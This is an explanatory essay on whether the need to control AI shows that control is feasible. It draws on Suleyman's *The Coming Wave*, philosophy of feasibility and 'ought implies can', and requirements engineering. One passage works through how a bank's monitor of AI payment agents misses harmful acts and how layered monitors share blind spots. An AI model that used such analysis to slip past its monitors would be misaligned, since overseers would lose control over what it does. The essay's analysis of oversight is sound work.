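# Whether the need to control AI shows that AI can be controlled

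## What the claim that AI must be controlled can mean

People control an artificial intelligence (AI) system when they can reliably prevent or reverse what it does. Many researchers, legislators and company heads believe that advanced AI must stay under human control, mostly because a system that nobody can correct or stop might do damage that nobody can repair. Whether anyone can achieve such control is a separate question that requires its own evidence. The need for control is easy to confuse with the possibility of it because "must" can mean either that something is needed or that the speaker feels sure of it.

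Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, has expressed both the need to contain AI and doubt that it can be done. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar, ends its first chapter with two sentences: "Containment is not, on the face of it, possible" and "And yet for all our sakes, containment must be possible." Chapter 1 is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and chapter 13 is titled "Containment Must Be Possible".

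The book's glossary defines containment as the "ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an excerpt from the book on his website, describes it as interlocking technical, social and legal mechanisms that work at every level. He asks readers to think of guardrails that keep people in charge when a technology threatens more harm than good, rather than a magic box with the technology sealed inside (except perhaps for rogue malware or pathogens). Containment covers a whole family of technologies as they spread around the world, above all AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things), so it is a bigger job than controlling one AI system. A company could fully control its own model, and containment would still fail if a stranger ran a stolen copy without safeguards.

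The case for "not possible" takes up most of the book. Nearly every foundational technology has become cheaper and easier to use, and then spread widely. Suleyman thinks AI and synthetic biology will be harder than usual to contain because they serve almost any purpose, improve very quickly, let small actors have huge effects, and increasingly act on their own. States want them for strategic advantage, firms want them for profit, and researchers publish openly. He doesn't think giving them up would be safer. He argues that technologically stagnant societies are prone to collapse, and that the surveillance needed to control the technology tightly could itself produce a dystopia.

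Suleyman does not argue here that containment is possible *because* people need it. He grants that nobody yet has a plan, asks whether there is "even a slim chance", and says of his own pessimism, "There is nothing I want more than to be proven wrong here". To support the possibility, he offers ten proposals, which range from technical safety research and audits to export controls and treaties. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review for Issues in Science and Technology, find several of them naive. They object that an "Apollo program" for AI safety treats the problem like a Moon landing, when it has more in common with ending poverty. This dispute is about whether the steps would work, so it is relevant to whether containment is possible.

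### Five claims in one sentence

"AI must be controlled" can carry at least five claims, and a speaker may assert one of them while a listener hears another.

| Claim | In full | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Need | A certain goal is out of reach without control | Study of the harm, and of other routes to the goal |
| Duty | A named person or body owes it to others to provide control | Ethics, law, contracts |
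| Feasibility | A named agent can achieve control by a named time at a bearable cost | Testing, engineering, knowledge of institutions |
| In place | Control exists now, over this system | Inspection of the system and of the people around it |
| Shown | Someone has evidence, good enough for the stakes, that control exists | Scrutiny of that evidence |

Some inferences up the table are safe. If someone has really shown that control is in place, then it is in place, and so it was feasible, at least for whoever achieved it, at that time and with the resources and trade-offs it required. Whether the same people could do it again with a more capable system is a separate question. Each step down the table needs its own argument.

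A need to control AI may not imply a duty to control it, because "safety requires control of AI" can be read in two ways. It may be an instruction to a company, or only a description of what a safe world would contain. *The feasibility issue*, Southwood's survey of the philosophical work on feasibility, reports the philosopher Anca Gheaus's observation that sentences like "justice requires Australia to close its offshore processing centres for asylum-seekers this week" have the same two readings. The sentence can be a demand on Australia, or a remark that there will be no full justice until the centres close. The remark can be true while the demand is false, and Gheaus thinks this happens precisely when nobody could close the centres in a week.

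The passive voice in "AI must be controlled" helps to blur this, because it doesn't say who should do the controlling. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), tells engineers to write each requirement in the active voice, with the responsible party as the subject. For example, "The operator must be able to halt the system within one second" at least identifies who would do the controlling.

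Some philosophers would infer feasibility from duty using the principle that ought implies can, under which an agent has a duty to do something only if the agent is able to do it. There is no similar principle for inferring that a feasible safeguard is in place, since a firm may know exactly how to install one and leave it out to save money.

Control can be in place without having been shown to be. For example, an operator may have a working stop button that nobody has ever pressed under realistic conditions. Perhaps more often, an organisation lists its mechanisms, such as a monitoring tool, a review board and a written policy, and takes the list as proof that it can control its AI. Suleyman's descriptions of containment as both an ability and a set of mechanisms leave room for this mistake, since a firm can have all the mechanisms and still lack the ability.

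"Must" is also ambiguous, independently of the differences among the five claims. "You must leave by six to catch the train" states what is needed to achieve a goal. "You must buy a ticket" states a duty. "That must be the train now" states a confident conclusion, which is as strong as the speaker's evidence for it, such as a noise on the line. Only the third sentence makes a claim about what is the case.

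Suleyman's "containment must be possible" can be read in all three senses. As a statement of means, it is true if the need is real, because if human welfare depends on containment, it also depends on containment being possible. As a statement of duty, it means that somebody should *make* containment possible, which fits the ten steps. As a confident conclusion, it would contradict the sentence just before it and would be hard to reconcile with his admission that no one has a plan. "For all our sakes" also suggests a goal or a duty, since it gives no grounds for a prediction.

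The same chapter does describe people drawing the confident conclusion. At a university seminar on technology risks, a speaker explained how cheap machines for making DNA had become and said that a single person could probably kill a billion people. The audience shifted in their seats and objected that "surely there had to be some effective mechanisms for control". They named places where controls might go (databases, hardware), but in Suleyman's telling nobody had checked whether the controls were there. They objected because the alternative would be so bad. He calls this pessimism aversion, the habit of avoiding a conclusion because it is frightening. Mitcham and Fuchs ask whether Suleyman's own proposals are a case of it.

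### What a necessary condition proves

The claim of need has a definite logical form. Let G stand for a good outcome and C for control. To say that people need control is to say "G only if C": there is no way to have G without C. A pessimist can then argue:

1. There is a good outcome only if there is control.
2. Control is impossible.
3. So a good outcome is impossible.

The argument is valid, which means that anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. In the notation of modal logic, with □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly", the first premise is □(G → C). It follows that ◇G → ◇C: if a good outcome is possible, so is control. Deny ◇C and ◇G goes with it. (With a weaker first premise, on which G without C merely never happens, the conclusion weakens as well. The good outcome will not come about, though it might have.)

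The first premise does not show that control is possible. If control and a good outcome were both impossible, the premise would still be true, because there would be no case of a good outcome without control.

A medical case makes the same point. *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) mentions a disease that people want to eradicate but for which no one has yet discovered a vaccine. If eradication depends on a vaccine, "We need a vaccine" is true for the same reasons in the year before the discovery and the year after it, even though the feasibility of eradication has changed.

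An optimist can run the argument the other way, but only with a further premise, which usually goes unspoken:

1. There is a good outcome only if there is control.
2. Things will turn out well.
3. So there will be control, and therefore control is possible.

This argument is also valid. A weaker second premise, that things *can* turn out well, would be enough to conclude that AI can be controlled. So the optimist and the pessimist may agree completely that AI must be controlled, but disagree about which further premise they are justified in adding.

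If a good outcome never comes without control, it can be no more probable than control: P(G) ≤ P(C). Someone who gives control a one in five chance can therefore give a good outcome at most that chance, and someone who is 90 percent sure of a good outcome must be at least 90 percent sure of control. The same inequality supports both inferences, and which one to draw depends on which of the two probabilities has evidence behind it. If an optimist's confidence in a good outcome rests on assuming that somebody will get AI under control, the argument from that outcome to control is circular.

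The independent evidence usually offered for a good outcome is the historical record. Suleyman and Bhaskar fairly present the objection that societies have coped with every technology so far and that many prophets of doom have been wrong. This is a real argument from past cases, and its strength depends on how closely AI resembles them. Suleyman thinks the resemblance is poor because of the four features. Anyone who disputes his reasons is arguing from the technology and its history, and no longer from the need for control.

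The first premise is also open to challenge, because need is relative to a goal. If the goal is only to avoid an AI catastrophe, control of advanced AI is unnecessary if nobody builds it. Suleyman rejects that option, citing stagnation and the incentives that make a ban unlikely, so the goal of containment in his book is to have the benefits of the technology while avoiding both a catastrophe and a surveillance state. A reader with a less ambitious goal may need less control, or none if they are willing to give up the technology. Someone might also hold that an advanced system could behave well with nobody able to correct it. In that case P(G) can exceed P(C), by as much as the probability of reaching the goal without control.

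### What "feasible" means

If the need to control AI leaves open whether AI can be controlled, that question has to be answered some other way, which requires a clear sense of what "can be controlled" means. Political philosophers have done most of the work on what makes something feasible, largely since 2007, because they often criticize one another's theories as infeasible. In *Political Feasibility* (2012), Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if people could actually bring it about. They treat feasibility as a relation between agents, the actions they might take, the outcomes, and a historical setting.

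In *Understanding Political Feasibility*, Lawford-Smith (2012) builds the definition by adding three conditions to the rough idea. There must be an agent who could bring the outcome about, either a person or a group organised well enough to decide and act together. The agent must have some action open to it that gives the outcome a chance above zero. That action must be available within the relevant period. Her example is a vineyard whose grapes will soon spoil. Picking all the grapes is feasible if a fruit-pickers' union has nothing else to do, but close to hopeless if there is only one picker for miles around, however hard she works.

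The definition comes in two versions. The binary one sorts outcomes into feasible and infeasible:

BF(O) if and only if ∃A such that P(O | A) > 0

An outcome O is feasible in this sense if some agent has an action A that gives it any chance at all. Only hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, can reduce the chance to nothing, though some hard constraints are temporary or apply to one agent only, like the absolute limit of a builder's budget. Almost everything passes this test, and Lawford-Smith thinks it is of little use in politics for that reason. She puts more weight on a version that comes in degrees:

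SF(O) = P(O | max A)

Here the feasibility of an outcome O is the probability of O given the best action open to the agent. Soft constraints, whether economic, institutional or cultural, lower this probability but do not make it zero.

Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, thinks the binary test is too easy to pass. When Nigeria's president said that a continental free-trade regime for Africa was not feasible by 2017, he did not mean that it would break a law of nature. Wiens models feasibility on the economist's production frontier, the boundary of what an economy can produce with its inputs. An outcome is feasible only if people could achieve it with resources they can obtain, including technology, institutions and motivation as well as money. People can increase these resources by investing some of them, but they cannot use what they invest for something else.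 Wiens presents the resource condition only as a necessary one, so an outcome that meets it may still be infeasible.

For AI, the disagreement mainly affects how to interpret the word "infeasible". In Lawford-Smith's binary sense, an outcome is infeasible if no agent has any chance of bringing it about within the period in question, though it may be feasible in a later period. In Wiens's sense, an outcome is infeasible if people could not achieve it with anything they could obtain from their current situation. Hamlin also distinguishes absolute feasibility, which depends on the true laws of nature, from feasibility relative to what people know at the time. Space flight was always feasible in the absolute sense, but it was infeasible relative to what people knew in the early twentieth century.

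It helps to ask which limit a safeguard runs up against. From the most rigid to the most pliable, with invented illustrations:

- Logical: no system can obey two people who give it contradictory orders.
- Physical and biological: no human can read and approve a thousand actions a second.
- Technical: the safeguard depends on a detector that nobody knows how to build.
- Economic: two experts could check every action, at a price that no customer would pay.
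- Political: the safeguard works only if a rival government adopts it too.

*On the notion of political feasibility* (Majone, 1975) defines a proposal as feasible if it satisfies all the relevant constraints, so passing four of these tests is not enough. Majone also warned that people use "politically infeasible" much more loosely than "technically infeasible" or "economically infeasible", where they can point to the constraints involved. For that reason, claims that a treaty on AI could never happen deserve some suspicion, as do claims that it could.

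#### If the agent tries

An outcome can be feasible even when it is very unlikely, so probability alone does not measure feasibility. In one of Southwood's examples, Australia will almost certainly not invade Tuvalu, though it easily could. Geoffrey Brennan and Southwood therefore proposed in 2007 that an outcome is feasible for an agent if the agent would be reasonably likely to succeed if it tried. The condition that the agent tries separates what it cannot do from what it will not do. Oversight of an AI system means that people, or tools acting for them, watch what the system does and can correct or stop it. A company that never funds work on oversight has not found out that it is infeasible.

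Lawford-Smith applies the clause to one agent at a time. In judging what an agent can achieve, its own reluctance does not count, but other people's reluctance does, as part of the circumstances. If an AI company asks whether it is feasible for it to slow the whole industry down, its own willingness is assumed. Its competitors' reluctance is a soft constraint, possibly a severe one, so the answer may be "barely". The answer changes if the question is about all the companies as a single organised body, provided that such a body exists.

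The clause faces two objections. Southwood describes a swimmer with a pathological fear of jellyfish who could save a drowning person if he tried but cannot bring himself to try. Under the definition, the rescue is feasible, which many people find wrong. Wiens points out that decent motives can also stop someone from acting. When the stakes are high and nobody can be sure that others will cooperate, a well-meaning but cautious agent may lack the motivation to go first. He suggests the collapse of international economic cooperation between the world wars as an example. AI companies racing each other might claim to be in the same position. The two camps dispute whether that would count as an inability or an excuse.

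#### For whom, by when, at what cost

The "we" in "We must control AI" often does not refer to an agent. Lawford-Smith excludes unorganised crowds from her definition because a crowd has no way to decide on an action and carry it out. In a passage that Mitcham and Fuchs quote, Suleyman concedes that there is "no functional 'we'" in such sentences and proposes building one. Southwood thinks Lawford-Smith's exclusion is too strict for politics, where the interesting question is often whether a scattered collection of people *could* become an agent. Still, whether control is feasible can depend on who is supposed to exercise it. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* for the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, accept his account of the problem but reject his choice of the nation-state as the agent. They argue that no single state should expect to contain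 technologies that almost anyone could come to use, and that cooperation would require states to give up some sovereignty.

Whether something is feasible depends on the date, because abilities change. Lawford-Smith cannot speak Portuguese, but she can enrol in a class, so speaking it is infeasible for her this afternoon but feasible in a few years. Similarly, an oversight method that researchers will probably have in five years is no safeguard for a system that goes on sale next month.

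Some philosophers define a thing as feasible only if people can achieve it without undue sacrifice. Southwood objects that "is it feasible?" and "is it worth it?" are different questions. Lawford-Smith agrees, noting that flying in grape-pickers from several countries away is feasible but silly. For practical purposes, it is enough to state the sacrifice openly. Southwood describes how people go wrong when they leave it out. They judge a carbon-neutral economy infeasible when they only have grounds to say that a carbon-neutral economy *without higher petrol prices* is infeasible. Similarly, "effective oversight of AI is infeasible" may be short for "effective oversight that does not slow the product down is infeasible". Hamlin's idea of co-feasibility is also relevant, because a company may be able to review every action, respond instantly, or keep its prices low, but not do all three together.

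A safeguard is feasible, then, if a particular agent who tries to achieve it has a reasonable chance of succeeding by a particular time and at a bearable cost. Whether a safeguard meets these conditions depends on the technology and the people around it. Suleyman lists some of the relevant facts when he asks what makes a technology easier to contain. Governments could ban CFCs, the refrigerant gases, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes existed. Advanced chips require rare skills and highly concentrated supply chains, which helps containment for now. General-purpose software that keeps getting cheaper is much harder to contain. A greater danger would not in itself change any of these facts, although it might lead people to spend more and so change what they can achieve.

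### Need and feasibility in a specification

Engineers who write specifications routinely have to separate need from feasibility. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. It sets nine criteria for each individual requirement, and a summary by the vendor Modern Requirements lists "necessary" and "feasible" separately. A requirement is necessary if removing it would leave a gap in what the system has to do.

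INCOSE's guide has the same two entries and explains where they come from. A requirement should be necessary because it is derived from a need. It should be feasible because someone will accept it as an obligation, and the agreement ought to be fair. The guide counts a requirement as feasible if it can be met within limits such as cost, schedule, technology and law at an acceptable risk. A further entry, "verifiable", covers whether anyone could demonstrate that the finished system meets the requirement.

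Two of the guide's rules apply directly to talk about AI. The first is to avoid unachievable absolutes, such as 100 percent reliability, "always" and "never". The second is to avoid escape clauses, such as "so far as is possible" and "to the extent practical". The requirement "Humans must always be able to stop the system" breaks the first rule, and changing it to "humans must be able to stop the system where practicable" breaks the second. The guide recommends a measurable target instead.

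Suppose a bank wants to let AI agents handle payments. It expects them to attempt 10,000 harmful acts a year, by mistake or because fraudsters have tricked them. A program called a monitor reads each act and blocks those it classes as harmful. Each harmful act that gets through costs £100,000, and the bank can bear losses of £1 million a year. So the plan is tolerable only if the monitor misses at most 10 of the 10,000, or 0.1 percent. In a trial with 10,000 planted harmful acts, the best monitor the bank's testers can find misses 500, or 5 percent.

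The limit of 10 misses depends on how much each miss costs and how much the bank can afford to lose. The figure of 500 misses comes from testing the monitor. If each miss cost only £2,000, the bank could tolerate 500 of them, and the same monitor would be good enough. If a new monitor missed only 50, the bank could still tolerate no more than 10. Either number can change without the other changing, so the bank can't work out one by studying the other.

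The trial also doesn't prove that 10 is out of reach, because it measured only the monitors on the market that day. If the bank added a second monitor with the same miss rate, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 25 acts would get past both (5 percent of 500). A third monitor would reduce that to about one. But monitors tend to share blind spots. If each extra monitor caught only half of what the others missed, the bank would need seven in all to get below 10. Again, testing would have to show which of these is closer to the truth. It would also have to measure how much legitimate business the monitors would block, since a monitor could avoid missing anything by blocking every payment.

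Showing that the target has been met takes even more work. If the testers plant harmful acts at random, the monitor must catch about 3,000 in a row before they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. A monitor that has caught 300 out of 300 may well be good enough for the bank, but the testers can only be that confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 100, which is ten times the rate the plan allows.

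## Whether a duty to control AI implies the ability to do so

Duty looks like a better route from need to possibility. If a company *ought* to control its AI, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible, then it seems that the company can control it. The argument relies on the principle that ought implies can, which most moral philosophers accept in some form. Cohen, in *An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, states it with a time attached:

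Necessarily, if at time t an agent A ought to do X, then at t A can do X.

The "ought" here is objective, meaning that it depends on the facts and not on what the agent believes. In Cohen's example, a man about to press a lift button that will set off a deadly explosion ought not to press it, even though he has no idea what it will do. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, takes "can" to mean ability plus opportunity, so a strong swimmer fifty miles from a drowning child cannot save the child in the relevant sense. The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji's definition, which *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* quotes, adds that the agent must be psychologically able to act and that success must not be strictly out of the agent's control.

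The principle has a logically equivalent form, its contrapositive:

If at t A cannot do X, then it is not the case that at t A ought to do X.

People use the principle that "ought" implies "can" to argue either forward, from a duty to an ability, or backward, from an inability to the absence of a duty. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher usually credited with the principle, argued forward. "Duty commands nothing but what we can do", he wrote, so if the moral law commands people to become better, they must be capable of it. Gardner (2013), in *Reasons and Abilities*, accepts the attribution but finds it misleading, because people who invoke the principle today usually argue backward. Stern (2004), in *Does ‘Ought’ Imply ‘Can’?*, also thinks that some recent writers use the principle in ways that Kant did not. Christine Korsgaard reads Kant as concerned only with psychological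 ability, which would mean that his own principle has no bearing on engineering, but *Some Contemporary Issues about Ought Implies Can* rejects her reading.

### Whose duty it is

The principle that "ought" implies "can" applies only to an "ought" that falls on some agent. "There ought to be no famines" specifies no agent, and it can be true even when no person or government could prevent every famine.

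Vranas (2024) argues in *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can* that something can be obligatory without being obligatory for anyone. In one of his examples, a town bans dogs from its courthouse and makes one person solely responsible for enforcing the ban. That person dies and has not yet been replaced. The ban is still in force, so there ought to be no dogs in the courthouse, but nobody has a duty to remove a stray. In another example, a fire code requires every building to have an emergency exit, but the legislators could not agree whether to make owners or builders responsible. A building without an exit violates the code, even though the code leaves open who must provide one.

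An "ought" of this kind does not imply "can". Vranas suggests a weaker condition, historical contingency, which means roughly that events so far have not settled the matter. An "ought" that expresses an ideal may require even less. Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, follows a standard theory in linguistics on which "ought" picks out the best of the possible worlds under discussion. People expressing an ideal consider a very wide range of worlds, including ones that nobody could bring about. "There ought to be no famines" therefore requires only that a world without famines be logically possible.

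"AI ought to remain under human control" often works like the fire code, as a standard for the world that nobody in particular has a duty to meet. Another of Vranas's examples suggests how this happens even when everyone involved has duties. If you and I have each promised to vote, it is obligatory that we both vote, but neither of us has a duty to see to it that *both* of us do. Similarly, each AI company may have a duty to keep its own models from being stolen. Success by all of them could be something that ought to happen without being any one company's duty, and in that case we can't infer that some agent is able to make it happen.

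### From duty to ability

Suppose, then, that the duty does fall on a particular developer:

1. The developer ought to control its system.
2. If the developer ought to control its system, it can.
3. So the developer can control its system.

The argument is valid, but it can't persuade anyone who is unsure of the conclusion. Someone who accepts that "ought" implies "can" has to settle whether the developer can control the system before asserting that the developer ought to. The duty can't be more probable than the ability, just as a good outcome can't be more probable than the control it depends on.

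Someone who is more confident in the duty than in the ability could restore consistency by becoming more confident in the ability, but they would need evidence for it. The usual grounds for the duty, that the system is dangerous and that the developer made it, don't provide that evidence, because both could be true of a system that nobody can control. If anything, the danger is slight evidence against the ability, because systems that nobody can control tend to be more dangerous.

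The danger of AI does support a weaker duty, such as "control it if you can" or "try to control it". The principle that "ought" implies "can" applies to these duties too, but a duty to try implies only an ability to try. A company can hire researchers and pay for tests whether or not the research will succeed.

A duty is sometimes good evidence of an ability. When a supervisor tells a new engineer to close a valve, the engineer can reasonably infer that the valve closes, but only because the supervisor knows the plant. Similarly, if a regulator tests a method of control and then makes it compulsory, the rule is as good evidence that the method works as the testing was, but a rule written because the danger alarmed everyone is no evidence. Kant could start from the duty because he thought that people are directly aware of the moral law, and because what it requires here is a better will. His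 argument that the highest good must be possible, since people have a duty to promote it, is a more ambitious inference of the same kind. We can't start from a duty to control a particular piece of software in the same way, because nobody is directly aware of such a duty.

The ability the principle guarantees may also be weaker than the ability people want. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe can still turn the dial to any number, so in a sense they can open it. Engineers can likewise type any program, including the one that would make their system controllable, if such a program exists. Control is feasible only if they have a reasonable chance of finding that program in time and without unacceptable sacrifices.

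Rejecting the principle does not help the argument either. If a duty can remain after the ability to fulfil it is lost, the developer may have a duty to control its system without being able to, and the second premise is false.

### From inability to no duty

The backward use has better support. It infers that someone has no duty to do something from the fact that they can't do it. R. M. Hare imagined a gale driving him towards the French coast. If he has no influence over whether he lands in France, he can't deliberate about whether to land there, so it makes no sense for him to ask whether he ought to. David Copp describes a swimmer, Aurelia, who would like to rescue a drowning man. Sharks would attack her before she reached him, which seems enough to show that morality does not require her to rescue him.

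In other cases, people seem to have duties they can't fulfil. Even incompetent teachers ought to explain things clearly, and a kleptomaniac seems to have a duty not to steal. Bradley tries to accommodate both sets of cases by distinguishing three uses of "ought": to express an ideal, to guide a decision, and to assign praise or blame. The claim that a developer ought to have its system under control can be true as an ideal even if control is impossible. It is useless as guidance to a developer with no means of control, so Bradley thinks that "ought" does imply "can" when it is used to guide a decision. As blame, the claim is fair if the developer could have controlled the system or is to blame for being unable to.

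A developer that claims it has no duty to control its system because it cannot do so has to show that it was really unable to at the time in question, not just that it would rather avoid the burden. Even a real inability removes only the duty to control the system. The developer may still be able to warn its customers or withdraw the product, and so may have a duty to do that.

#### Inability that the agent caused

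Arguing from inability to the absence of a duty is hardest to defend when the agent caused the inability. Vranas opens his defence of the principle that "ought" implies "can" with a student who promised to hand in a paper by 9 am but went to the cinema instead of writing it. At 8:57 the student invokes the principle, telling the professor that the duty no longer exists because nobody can write a paper in three minutes.

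Some philosophers conclude that the duty persists and that the principle is false. A defender of the principle can agree with the student that the duty no longer holds at 8:57, but deny that this is an excuse. The night before, the student could have written the paper and had a duty to make sure it was handed in. Going to the cinema violated that duty, and nothing that is true at 8:57 can undo the violation, so the student is to blame on this view too.

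Suppose a developer can control its system while it runs on the developer's own servers, but then publishes the model for anyone to download. The developer can no longer stop the copies. If a duty implies the ability to fulfill it, the developer no longer has a duty to stop them, but people can still blame it for giving up that ability.

The answer works less well for a developer that could never have controlled its system, since the student could at some point have written the paper. Under the principle, this developer never had a duty to control the system, so it could not have violated one earlier. The developer with the most dangerous product would then have the best excuse, which would be a strange result.

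### Two readings of a conditional duty

The excuse fails if the developer had a different duty, one that it could have complied with. Compare two sentences:

- If you build it, you ought to control it.
- You ought to see to it that, if you build it, you control it.

The two sentences sound alike, but they differ in what "ought" applies to. Let B stand for "the developer builds the system", C for "the developer controls the system", and O for "the developer ought to see to it that". The first sentence is then B → O(C), where "ought" applies only to controlling the system, and the second is O(B → C), where "ought" applies to the whole conditional.

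On the reading B → O(C), a developer who builds the system has a duty to control it. But by the principle that ought implies can, there is no such duty when control is impossible. Together, the rule and the principle would then imply that the developer does not build the system, and no moral rule can guarantee that. Anyone who accepts the principle therefore has to weaken the rule to "if you build it, you ought to control it if you can", which places no duty on a developer whose system nobody can control.

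On the reading O(B → C), the duty is to avoid a combination, building without controlling. The developer can comply by building the system and controlling it, or by not building it. Most people already think about dangerous animals in this way. If you keep a tiger, keep it in a cage, and if no cage will hold it, don't keep a tiger. The same reasoning, step by step:

1. The developer ought to see to it that, if it builds the system, it controls it: O(B → C).
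2. The developer cannot control the system, whatever it does: ¬◇C.
3. So every course of action open to it that includes building also includes failing to control: □(B → ¬C).
4. So the developer can comply with the duty in line 1 only by not building: □((B → C) → ¬B).
5. If an agent ought to achieve something, and a certain step is the only way to achieve it, the agent ought to take that step.
6. So the developer ought not to build the system: O(¬B).

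In this argument, the impossibility of controlling AI creates a duty not to build it. This is consistent with the principle that ought implies can, as long as the developer is able to refrain from building, as companies normally are. The duty covers only what the developer itself builds, because it may not be able to stop its competitors.

Line 1 of the derivation is a moral claim and needs an argument, presumably that a developer may not expose other people to a serious danger that it cannot stop. The claim is plausible for a system that could do grave harm, but not for a chess program. Line 2 has to hold for this developer over the relevant period. If control will be possible in five years, the developer only has a duty not to build the system yet, and if the developer can reliably shut the system down before it does harm, the developer does have control. Line 5 resembles a rule of deontic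 logic, the logic of duties. If the rule is stated too broadly, it has the odd consequence that anyone with a duty to post a letter has a duty to post it or burn it. Restricting the rule to steps that an agent must take to comply avoids this.

The duty in line 6 could also conflict with other duties. A developer might argue that a more reckless competitor will build the system anyway, and that the developer can do some good by building it first. That good would have to outweigh the duty not to build, and the argument does not show that control is possible.

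The derivation also stops at line 2 if control is merely uncertain. If the developer's best effort has an 80 percent chance of success, control is possible, and the conclusion that the developer ought not to build requires a further premise about how much risk the developer may impose on other people. Such a premise is easy to find when the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent.

If the developer builds an uncontrollable system anyway, it can no longer comply with the duty in line 1, so the principle implies that the duty lapses. But the developer violated the duty by building the system when it could still have refrained, just as the student did by going to the cinema. Because the duty is objective, this is true even if the developer had good reason to think it could control the system. In that case, like the man at the lift, it did what it ought not to have done, though people might not blame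 it.

### What people say about impossible duties

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can" because of what the two words mean. If so, competent speakers should refuse to say that someone ought to do what they know the person can't do. Buckwalter and Turri tested this in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (2015), which reports eight experiments with 846 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant read a short story, nearly always about someone unable to do something. In seven of the experiments, every participant then picked one of four statements, each saying both whether the person had the duty and whether they could fulfil it. In the eighth, half of the participants answered about blame instead.

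| Story | Reason for the inability | People | Share choosing "has the duty, but is unable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Walter has promised to collect Brown from the airport | Car accident, or depression | 80 | 80%, 88% |
| 2. A playground safety worker sees broken glass | Paralysed legs, or a panic attack | 160 | 88% to 98% |
| 3. The airport story, about Walter or about "you" | As in 1 | 164 | 73% to 91% |
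| 4. A lifeguard sees two people drowning | They are too far apart to save both | 41 | 93% |
| 5. A man alone in a park sees a girl drowning | Legs paralysed suddenly, or since birth | 81 | 88%, 95% |
| 6. The same man and girl | He can't swim fast enough, or no human could | 81 | 90%, 95% |
| 7. The same, asking about moral or legal duty | Paralysed legs (half read that he was able) | 160 | 78% for the moral duty, if unable |
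| 8. The airport story, asking about duty or blame | Car accident | 79 | 85% of those asked about duty |

The sixth experiment is the most similar to the case of a safeguard that nobody could provide. Of the participants who read that no human could swim fast enough, 95 percent still said that the man ought to save the girl. The wording may have raised this figure, because the alternative was that he "ought not" to save her, which sounds like it forbids the rescue. Buckwalter and Turri repeated the fifth experiment with 80 new people, using the phrase "does not have a duty" instead, and 85 to 88 percent still said there was a duty, even though it was impossible to fulfill.

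Participants treated legal obligation and blame differently from moral obligation. In the seventh experiment, 74 percent said the paralysed man had no *legal* obligation. In the eighth, 97 percent of those asked about blame said Walter was unable to get to the airport and was not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that common sense rejects "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

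Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, ran three experiments on how blame for an inability affects judgments of what someone ought to do. In the first, Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon, thirty minutes' drive away. In one version his car breaks down on the way, and 68 percent of participants denied that at 11:45 he still ought to meet Brown at noon. In the other he stays at home until it is too late because he doesn't feel like going, and 60 percent said that he still ought to. The second experiment had 195 participants and involved a breakdown that was not Adams's fault. Participants' "ought" ratings correlated with how much they blamed Adams, but had no significant relation to whether they thought he could keep his promise. In the third, half of the participants said that an agent ought to keep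 a promise that the agent was to blame for being unable to keep. Blame had no such effect when the agent had merely wanted to do something.

In *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) argue from these results that "can" is not part of what "ought" means. Being male is part of what "bachelor" means, so competent speakers who know that Pat is not male will not call Pat a bachelor. But many competent speakers will say that Adams ought to do what he cannot do. As one participant put it, "Adams won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to". Henne and colleagues find it hard to see what else could make it true that "ought" implies "can", and they suspect that philosophers have confused duty with blame.

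#### Whether the participants meant it

Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa replied with six studies in *Does ought imply can?* (2017). They suspected that people who chose "obligated, but not able" were summarising the airport story, in which Walter first acquires a duty and then has an accident. Their first study gave 123 people the same story with differently worded answers. With the original wording, 88 percent chose "obligated, but not able". When the choice was between "obligated, *even if* not able" and "not obligated, *because* not able", only 5 percent chose the first. Mentioning the inability before the duty was enough to lower the figure from 88 to 47.5 percent.

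In the second study, 31 participants chose "obligated, but not able" and agreed that Walter really was unable. When asked what they had meant, 23 of them said that they did *not* mean he was still under the obligation after the accident. The sample is small, but this is probably the most telling result in the debate, because it comes from the people whose answers seemed to refute the principle.

The other four studies used clearer stories and asked whether the person was *still* obligated "under these circumstances". All but one of 127 people said that Walter was not. So did 86 percent of 86 people asked about the playground worker, 79 percent of 42 asked about the lifeguard, and 73 percent of 41 asked about the man who sees the girl drowning. To check whether the words "because" and "even if" influenced the answers, the researchers left them out for half of the playground group, and the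 result hardly changed (84 percent instead of 88). Kurthy and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where people did not cause their own inability.

Cohen uses a study by Michael Hannon to extend the reply to self-inflicted inability. Hannon repeated the story in which Adams stays at home, and 70 percent of participants agreed that at 11:45 he still ought to meet Brown. Hannon then asked them to choose a fuller description of their view. Of those who had agreed, 58 percent chose the statement that Adams ought to *have met* Brown and should have left earlier. So at most about 29 percent of all participants believed that Adams had a duty to do the impossible. Cohen also doubts that a duty could persist because a person is at fault for being unable to fulfill it. If it did, a retired governor who was to blame for losing the chance to sign a bill twenty years ago would still have a duty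 to sign it.

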